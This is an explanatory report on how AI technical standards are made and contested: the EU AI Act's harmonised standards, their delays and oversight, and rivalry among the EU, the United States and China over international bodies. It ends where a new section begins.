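The European Union ties technical standards to AI law more closely than any American state does. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad requirements for AI systems that could seriously harm people and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards written by JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI. Companies that follow these standards gain a legal advantage. The Act is therefore a useful test case for relying on private committees to carry out public policy. The first standard came out in July 2026, about 15 months after the European Commission's original deadline.

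### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements", for example that a product must be safe, while European standards supply the technical details. The European Commission explained how it applies this method to AI when it replied in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

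The Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories and sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. These duties apply to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based. General-purpose models have separate duties, for which the Commission has relied on a code of practice.

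The Commission sent its request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request covered ten subjects, from risk management to the procedures for checking compliance. Hennessy and Mügge explain that Commission officials negotiate the terms of a request in advance, because the standards bodies have to accept it before work starts. In 2025 the Commission issued an amended version of M/593, M/613, to match the final text of the Act.

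JTC 21 writes the drafts. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and anyone can comment through those bodies. The national bodies normally vote again on the revised text before CEN and CENELEC publish it.

Next, the Commission checks whether the standard properly covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From then on, regulators must presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider can also comply without following the standard, but then it has to show that its own approach meets the requirements.

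The Act gives some providers a stronger incentive to apply harmonised standards. A company that sells facial recognition can assess its own system if it has fully applied them. Otherwise an independent body must assess the system, which costs money and takes time.

Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards bodies deliver nothing usable, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

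### What the Act leaves to the committee

Article 17 requires each provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for keeping its products in line with the law. The provider must test its system before, during and after development, and decide how often. The Act does not list the tests, and although it allows small providers to do less, it does not specify what they may leave out. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the Act doesn't define a detailed quality management standard, which is why the Commission asked for one.

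JTC 21 developed EN 18286, which the law firm CMS describes as turning Article 17 into controls that companies can carry out and auditors can check. The committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 instead because the European Commission had ruled it unsuitable, partly over its definition of risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define an acceptable level.

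Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. Tests show that it wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants in general but 7% of those who took a career break to look after children. The company can retrain the tool so that the figures become 5% and 6%. The gap shrinks from three percentage points to one, but the tool now makes more mistakes about most applicants.

A committee could set a maximum gap of two points, which the original tool would fail and the retrained one would pass. Or it could tell each company to choose its own limit before testing and write down its reasons, in which case either version could pass. The numerical limit protects applicants better, but it requires a committee of experts to decide how much unequal treatment the law permits, a decision the written procedure leaves to the company.

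Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It's hard to see how a standard could be that clear about a word like "acceptable" without interpreting the law. A two-point limit would be an interpretation, and letting each company set its own limit would leave room for arbitrary choices.

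### Why the standards were late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to apply them before most of the high-risk duties began in August 2026. But the Commission had sent its request a year before the EU adopted the Act, so JTC 21 spent its first months working from requirements that lawmakers could still change.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission reports that they found problems with the standards' level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. Consensus was hardest to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

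On 30 September that year, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC's newsletter. They accepted that some of the proposals met market needs. This is the opposite of the market-led system that the International Chamber of Commerce favours, because projects that companies wanted had to wait until after those required for the AI Act.

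The boards went further in mid-October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. JTC 21 was to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the second vote.

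Several committee members told the boards that this would weaken consensus. The objection has some merit, because under the new procedure the full working groups would see the six texts only for information and final comments. People outside the committee might lose more. When the second vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, so if a disability organisation found a serious flaw during the enquiry, companies could be using the flawed version for years.

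CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. CMS notes that the shortcuts relied on existing rules. National bodies could still vote down a bad draft. After the objections, according to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 drew up a plan to carry out the decision while taking experts' concerns into account.

ETUC's newsletter also gives the state of the main drafts in November 2025:

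| Subject | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Public enquiry, open until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, meaning automatic records of what a system does | International draft in SC 42, about to go to a vote |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the Commission for a preview before the enquiry |
| Risk management | Working group still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of the text |
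| Transparency and human oversight | Being drafted, with a newly approved scope |
| Accuracy and robustness | Being drafted, with a newly approved scope |
| Quality of datasets | Working draft expected in December |
| Bias | Working draft expected in December |

The standards on data and bias, where choices about fairness are hardest to avoid, were the furthest behind. The working group on quality management had agreed unanimously on the text of the first standard on 14 October, so that standard did not need the special drafting group. A management standard may be easier to agree on because it can let each company set the difficult limits itself. But datasets and bias are also technically difficult, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to politics.

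EN 18286 came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became a harmonised standard under the Act on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced this five days later. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard under the Act, so until then no provider could get a presumption of conformity for any part of it. In July, CEN-CENELEC still described its standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as forthcoming.

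EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. The company with the hiring tool can use the standard to show that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, but it still has to show by other means that its data are suitable and its tool is accurate enough.

By the time EN 18286 was cited, the EU had also moved the deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into products with their own safety laws got another year, until 2 August 2028. Late standards were one of the main arguments for the delay, because without it companies would have had to obey requirements that no harmonised standard yet explained.

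The new dates give companies more than 13 months to apply EN 18286, but job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. A private committee's timetable thus affected when a public law took effect. Companies that disliked the requirements benefited from the committee's slow progress, whether or not they had helped cause it.

### How the Commission steers the work

The Commission has handed the details to private bodies, so it needs ways to get standards that fit the law. Hennessy and Mügge call this a "delegation dilemma", because the EU wants both the experts' help and control over the result. They compared the Commission's dealings with CEN-CENELEC, with ISO and the IEC, and with the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), using more than fifty documents and interviews with ten people between October 2024 and March 2025. They mostly interviewed whoever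 was available. The interviews were off the record, so nobody else can check what was said, but the researchers compared it with the documents where they could.

The Commission has the most leverage over the three European standards bodies, because it helps fund them and because EU law gives them the exclusive right to write harmonised standards, which the EU could withdraw. ISO and the IEC don't need the EU's recognition to do their work, although losing it would hurt their standing, so the Commission mostly has to rely on persuasion with them.

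ETSI, where companies can be direct members and vote, is one example of this influence. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than the bodies that represent whole countries. The EU then passed Regulation 2022/2480, which allows only representatives of national standards bodies to make decisions on standards the Commission has requested. ETSI changed its rules to comply. The Commission also gave it only a secondary role in AI. ETSI's funding from the Commission and four neighbouring countries fell from just over €3 million to just under €1.5 million between 2021 and 2023, though Hennessy and Mügge found no public explanation and do not claim that it was a punishment.

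Under the 2022 rule, a company can no longer buy votes directly, but its employees can still join several national delegations. The rule changed much less at CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already voted, than at ETSI.

At JTC 21, the European Commission relies more on having its officials present. It told the Ombudsman that seven of them were registered as observers, five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and warn of problems, but do not vote or write the standards. One official told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in a working group by knowing the subject, not by political pressure.

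A Commission observer can still influence a standard without a vote. If an official says that a clause would prevent citation, the experts have a good reason to change it, because a harmonised standard without a citation is of little use to companies. The Commission strengthened this position by deciding to assess the AI standards itself. For other laws it usually relies on outside consultants, and it says their late involvement often led to rejections or further revisions. Early warnings save time, but they make it harder to distinguish advising on a standard from drafting it.

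Hennessy and Mügge regard the October 2025 decision as the most striking case. They call it unprecedented and say that it amounted to exceptional interference if the Commission's pressure led to it. In its reply to the Ombudsman a few months later, the Commission confirmed that it had "urged CEN and CENELEC to take action" on the delays. The reply shows that the Commission pressed for faster work, but not that it asked for a small drafting group or fewer votes.

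National bodies in the United States and Europe complained about the October decision, which fits Hennessy and Mügge's warning that open intervention could reduce the legitimacy of European standards. The shortcuts are easier to criticise than the officials' presence at meetings because they reduced other people's influence as well as increasing the Commission's.

### When a private document becomes part of EU law

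The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. The *James Elliott* case of 2016 began when an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone containing a mineral that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The contract referred to an Irish standard based on a harmonised one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written.

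The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, supervises the work and decides whether to give it legal effect.

This meant people had to pay to read part of the law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to know the law.

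EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as a paid download, but under the 2024 judgment anyone has strong grounds to ask the Commission for a copy. The ruling helps small companies and rejected job applicants but is less favourable to CEN and CENELEC, whose members earn money from selling standards.

Neither judgment settles whether the public can see how a standard was developed. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the Court did not decide whether people have a right to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's view is that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to the draft or the papers behind it. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it means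 that the public gains a right to see the text only after the committee has made its choices. Until then, people have only what they can learn from the public enquiry.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that investigated JTC 21's membership, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission must ensure that committees write them openly. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

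The European Commission replied that those rules would not suit a standards committee. Members of an expert group must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and much of the expertise. That objection doesn't apply to publishing affiliations, but the Commission said it didn't hold that information because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. It also said that publishing working papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

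The Commission disputed that industry dominates JTC 21. It said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that most of the experts came from companies and consultancies, but some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Publishing the experts' affiliations would resolve much of the disagreement.

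Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed the standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more in the process. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

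The complaint failed in its main claim because the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not broken the rules of good administration. But the Ombudsman treated the secrecy of the process as a problem worth fixing, even though the final review works. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, which has limited power over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so much depends on whether those bodies are willing to change.

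### Whether private committees should define fundamental rights

Some critics think that these committees should not be making such decisions at all, so more openness would not satisfy them. EU product laws traditionally deal with dangers that engineers can measure, such as the risk that a ladder will break. The AI Act uses the same method to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Hennessy and Mügge argue that how much bias a society should accept is an ethical question beyond the expertise of a standards body. They also cite legal scholars who worry that such private rule-making escapes democratic and judicial control.

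Standards committees do not make the final decisions about rights. The presumption of conformity covers only requirements of the AI Act, so a hiring tool can meet every harmonised standard and still break discrimination law. A rejected applicant can sue the employer, and a judge will decide what equality requires. But applicants rarely know how a tool ranked them, and many will never sue, so the standard may be the only protection that makes a practical difference to them.

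Defenders can also point to the Commission's review, which the Ombudsman found meaningful. However, the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It can refuse to cite a standard or cite it with restrictions, but cannot rewrite it. After years of delay, refusal would cause serious problems, as everyone on the committee would know.

Some of the best evidence for the defenders comes from organisations one might expect to object. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group, and the EU gives it an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286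 from the beginning and the standard strengthens safeguards for consumers. ANEC has also published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights.

AI systems also affect people other than consumers, workers and small companies, such as someone whom the police wrongly identify through facial recognition. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights take part in JTC 21's work, but they lack the guaranteed right to participate that ANEC and ETUC have.

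The critics' argument is strongest for standards that set limits, such as the two-point gap in the hiring example. It is weaker for standards that specify how to measure a gap or record a test, where experts know more than legislators and the stakes for rights are lower. Lawmakers could have set the limits themselves and left the measurements to JTC 21. They might have found it just as hard to agree, and one number would not suit both hiring and border control, but voters could have held them responsible for the limits they chose.

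Regulation 1025/2012, which governs how the Commission works with the European standards bodies, is under review. The Commission's evaluation, published in June 2025, found that civil society groups still struggle with the length and cost of the standard-setting process, even though their EU funding has grown. Hennessy and Mügge wrote that a revision was under way that autumn, and saw it as a chance for the EU to gain more influence over the standards bodies.

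A revised regulation could require CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' employers and clients, which would remove the Commission's excuse that it doesn't have the information. The Commission could also start without a new law by asking for the names of participating organisations in a future request. Its AI request already obliges the two bodies to report every six months on how they have included different interests.

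## How governments compete over AI standards

The EU can reform its own standards bodies, but it shares the international ones with governments that have their own plans for AI. *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (Lorenz, 2021) reports that China, the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany, Australia and the EU had all published AI standardisation strategies by 2021.

### What a country gains when its standard wins

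The simplest way for a country to gain from an international standard is for the standard to match how its companies already work. Those companies then don't have to change anything, while foreign rivals pay to redesign their products and retrain their staff.

Governments have a financial reason to want their own companies' patented technology in a standard. Some standards are impossible to follow without using a patented invention, and the patent's owner can charge for it, though it has usually promised reasonable terms. Suppose companies in country A make 100 million devices a year, companies in country B make 200 million, and the fee is $1 per device. B's companies pay A's companies $200 million a year if A's technology becomes the standard, and A's companies pay B's $100 million if B's technology does. The choice of standard therefore makes a difference of $300 million a year to A's companies,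 even if both technologies work equally well.

Standards can also affect access to markets. A government can keep foreign products out by making its own national standard compulsory. A country whose method becomes the international standard can challenge such barriers under trade law.

Finally, a government may care about what the technology does. A standard for cameras affects how easily the police can search the footage, and a standard for encryption affects who can read other people's messages.

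Much of the concern about AI standards comes from telecoms, where patents and market access matter most. Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm said at a panel in India that a telecoms company can't ship a product that doesn't comply with the standard, because phones have to work with the network, whereas AI safety standards usually arrive after the products (Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026). A country that wins an argument over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, will therefore earn little from patents, but it could earn more from a protocol that every AI agent has to use.

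### WAPI, a standard that won only at home

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its manufacturers found that foreign companies owned many of the patents they needed. The government responded by promoting Chinese technology as the basis for Chinese standards. One result was WAPI, a security method for wireless networks, which China published in 2003 as an alternative to the security in Wi-Fi.

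China planned to make WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold there from December 2003, with a grace period until the following June. It disclosed the encryption method only to a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these potential competitors, and perhaps show it their designs. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China. In March 2004 three members of the US cabinet wrote to the Chinese government to object, and in April China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

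China then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC, where it competed with IEEE's new security method for Wi-Fi, 802.11i. China argued correctly that Wi-Fi's original security was weak, but 802.11i also fixed the main problems. In 2006 the national bodies adopted 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused IEEE of unfair tactics, and a later attempt to revive the proposal also failed.

WAPI survived inside China. For years, regulators there approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and the company added both Wi-Fi and WAPI the next year. China's home market gave it the bargaining power that Krasner's theory predicts, but only enough to make manufacturers add a second standard to phones sold there. Other countries had no reason to switch from a standard that already worked.

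### The NSA's encryption methods

The United States has also used standards for its own purposes, and for years it was more successful. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers behind a secret key can work out the key. In 2005 ISO and the IEC included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in one of their standards, and NIST included it in its guidance the next year. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, had pushed for its inclusion in both.

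The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it calculates *sQ* and releases most of it as output. It also calculates *sP*, which gives it the next secret number. Nobody had a practical way to recover *s* from *sQ*, so the output looked safe to release.

But suppose the people who chose the points made sure that *P* = *dQ*, where *d* is a number only they know. They can multiply the output *sQ* by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which is the next secret number, and then predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

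In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by the US agency NIST, could contain a back door. They could not show that anybody had the key to it. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to one memo, the NSA had eventually become the "sole editor" of the international standard that included the generator. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had also paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

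In 2013 the NSA published two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. When it tried to add them to an ISO/IEC standard, experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected. Some said openly that they didn't trust the agency, and they complained that it had not fully explained its design choices. The NSA dropped the weaker versions in 2017, but the committee still refused to include the rest in 2018.

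Nobody had found a back door in Simon or Speck, and both ran well on cheap hardware. The committee may have rejected two good encryption methods because of what the NSA had done with an earlier one. But a government that loses the trust of one group of experts can still succeed with another. That same year, a different ISO/IEC committee accepted both methods for radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in a warehouse.

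### The American strategy

The introduction to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". On this view, the United States can set global standards mostly by selling its chips and models. If the rest of the world builds on them, it will adopt American methods without standards committees having to vote on them.

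The White House's AI Action Plan aims to use the US position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence", according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the White House criticises international organisations for burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, but wants the United States to take part anyway so that China doesn't fill the gap. Steptoe thought it unclear whether the administration would start new standards itself.

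NIST does much of the practical work. Its 2024 engagement plan sorted AI topics by how ready they were for standardisation. The plan assumed that private organisations would lead and that the government would help with research and staff. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that committees can use as a starting point. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tasked it with helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which combines support for industry-led standards with research on securing and identifying agents.

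People often call the US approach market-led, as in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The label has a good basis, because since 1982 the White House has directed federal agencies, in a circular, to prefer private standards to government ones unless that would be impractical or unlawful.

But the US government intervenes when it sees a threat to security or a serious rival, as the NSA's conduct shows. It can also reduce American influence by accident. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Huawei, and American engineers began avoiding standards meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technical information there might have broken the rules. In June 2020 the Commerce Department had to issue a rule to let them return. A purely market-led system would have had neither this problem nor an agency with orders to achieve dominance.

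The US government's intervention in AI is not well coordinated. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the federal government to access frontier models before release, but gave NIST only a consultative role, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists CAISI among nine American agencies and departments with a role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for model evaluation.

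The plan to set standards through exports has a weakness too, because customers have to trust that the supply will continue. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the following summer. Participants in a July 2026 meeting summarised by Brookings said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A country that fears losing access has a reason to choose standards that also work with Chinese models.

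### State planning in China

Under China's planned economy, the government coordinated every standard. It still sets the priorities, although companies and industry associations now write many of the texts. On 24 November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation said that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 cover particular uses, such as factories and cities, and the regulator coordinates 15 technical organisations to lead them.

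An official said the aim was to turn China's industrial experience into global standards. The choice of subjects fits that aim, since China has many automated factories and city monitoring systems. Standards based on them would save Chinese companies money and make their products easier to export.

China's AI safety standards support direct government control at home. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for generative AI services that list 31 risks. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A company must test its model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions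 and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for the safety assessment that regulators require before a public launch. A separate standard on labelling AI-generated content has been compulsory since September 2025. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, also covers risks familiar to safety researchers anywhere, including loss of control over AI and models that help people make weapons.

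Abroad, China promotes international organisations in which governments have the main role. In its July 2025 action plan, issued days after the American one, it backed developing AI standards under the ITU, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* reports. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts the Chinese plan's emphasis on collaboration and dialogue with the White House's competitive language.

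China has also created the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026) calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and sees it as a response to Pax Silica. Participants in the Brookings meeting called it more of an optics exercise, since no Western country and few African ones had joined.

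The new organisation is not yet a standards body. If it started to write standards and let any country join on equal terms, those standards might count as international under the test that the WTO's judges set in the tuna case. Governments would then have to consider them when regulating products, so the organisation could become more important than its current membership suggests.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

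Western officials who worry about China's influence often mention a *Financial Times* report of December 2019. Using leaked documents, the newspaper reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The drafts included examples of use, such as police checking people in public places and employers checking attendance. Human rights lawyers objected that these examples went beyond technical specifications and amounted to policy advice.

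The proposals were more worrying because they were made at the ITU, whose members are states and where civil society has little access to the technical groups. Poorer countries sometimes copy ITU standards into their own rules because they lack the staff to write alternatives. These countries were also important customers for Chinese surveillance equipment.

It is much less clear what came of the proposals. The *Financial Times* reported that the ITU had already approved one related standard, for smart street lights that can carry video cameras. By then, the ITU had been writing standards for video surveillance for about a decade. In its AI Action Plan, the White House revived the complaint that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition, but it didn't name a standard the ITU had adopted as a result.

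There is no well-documented case of a country changing its rules or buying different equipment because of an ITU standard. Sales of AI surveillance systems to governments had already grown before the ITU drafts were finished. In a September 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 that used it from American ones. A standard might still help later sales or make intrusive uses look normal, but nobody has measured either effect.

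*Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights* (Tripathi, 2025), a master's thesis, concludes that democratic countries have got language on fundamental rights into most new AI standards, while "authoritarian-leaning proposals" persist in areas such as surveillance. Tripathi relied on documents and secondary accounts and did not interview participants, so the thesis is better evidence of what the texts contain than of why they contain it.

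### Whether China dominates the standards bodies

The official count of 78 standards does not establish that China dominates, because it includes some still in development, which national bodies could reject. Leading a standard also usually means supplying its project leader, who cannot decide the text alone. SC 42 had 92 documents published or in development in July 2026. Even if all 29 of China's general standards were among them, they would make up just under a third. Some probably belong to other committees, since the list includes human-computer interaction.

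China sends many experts to SC 42 but has only one vote, so it cannot get a standard approved without support from many European and Asian countries.

China's lead is easiest to see at the ITU. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a testing system. A new ITU group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) is also Chinese-led. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues have planned and organised.

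His complaint suggests an explanation other than Chinese pressure: Western companies often put their effort elsewhere. Lorenz notes that American multinationals have driven information technology standards for years. They do much of this work in industry consortia and open-source projects, where the ITU has no say. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is an example.

A benchmark adopted at the ITU matters only if someone uses it. The leading American developers already have their own tests and little reason to replace them with a Chinese-led benchmark unless a government asks them to. But a country with no testing laboratory might adopt a ready-made one, and would then judge models by criteria written mostly by Chinese experts. China's influence may therefore grow first in countries that buy AI from others.

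### Where rivals still work together

The United States and China both still participate in SC 42, which has published dozens of documents even though a large enough group of countries could have blocked them. European and Chinese experts also work together directly. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, spoke about Europe's standards at a Shanghai conference in 2025 and recalled co-leading an IEC group on AI ethics with a Chinese colleague (CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

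The EU's 2022 standardisation strategy describes a global race over standards and calls for standards that reflect European interests and values. But EU companies export widely, so the EU also needs international standards that other countries will accept. It tries to get both by adopting international standards that fit its laws and explaining its own standards abroad when they don't.

ISO, the IEC and the ITU have tried to show unity. They held their first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024 and a second in Seoul in December 2025. In Seoul they promised to consider the social effects of AI, better understand how standards affect human rights, include more kinds of people in the work, and help countries build expertise. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's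 *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later reported about 270 participants from 49 countries.

The three organisations made these promises only for themselves and set no deadlines, and no government took on any obligations. No third summit appears to have taken place in 2026. The practical cooperation may last longer. In 2025 the ITU launched a shared database of AI standards that also includes texts from IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

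Cooperation between governments is less steady. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Less than three weeks later, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the United Nations, as AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible, since a government can refuse binding rules and still want common voluntary standards. But Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that consensus had become much harder to reach.

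### Rivalry over markets and disagreement over values

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether money could settle the dispute. If a country objects to a foreign standard because its companies would have to buy new equipment, someone could compensate them through side payments like those in Urpelainen's theory. If it objects because it distrusts the standard's author or rejects the standard's purpose, compensation won't resolve the objection.

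The dispute over WAPI was mostly about markets. Free licences and equal access would have answered many of the foreign companies' complaints, though not their unease about a secret encryption method. The NSA let anyone use Simon and Speck for free, but the committee still rejected them because its members feared for their own security. The dispute over the facial recognition drafts was only partly about markets. Chinese companies wanted customers, while the critics objected to the surveillance itself and would have objected just as much if the cameras had been American.

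AI agents could produce either kind of dispute. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought the United States and China might split over agent standards. If the split concerns how agents exchange data, companies can build software that translates between the two protocols, at some cost. A split over identification would be harder to work around. A rule that links every agent to a named person would help victims of fraud but also help a government find its critics. Countries might not divide neatly into two camps, since a new ITU group on verifying agents' identity has the support of Huawei, the French defence company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

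Some safety questions involve less disagreement over values. China and the United States can't agree on a standard that tests loyalty to socialist values, but neither wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a biological weapon. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the experts behind China's AI safety association, founded that year, as apparently sincere in their concern about catastrophic risks and interested in common international standards to reduce them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, call for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable. Chinese companies, BSI and the French safety organisation SaferAI were among the contributors to that work in November 2026.

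The report doesn't commit any government or company to act. Tripathi cites earlier research which found that experts from rival countries were willing to work together in standards organisations, but their governments were not ready to agree on ethical standards for AI. Even a shared test for weapons risks could be hard for governments to agree on, because a good test reveals which questions are dangerous and how capable a country's best models are. Rival governments might support the standard and still refuse to show each other their results.

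## Whether standards change what companies do

Governments compete over standards because they expect companies to act on them. But a company can adopt a standard and still work much as it did before. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from factories, because researchers can compare a factory's commitments with the pollution it released.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

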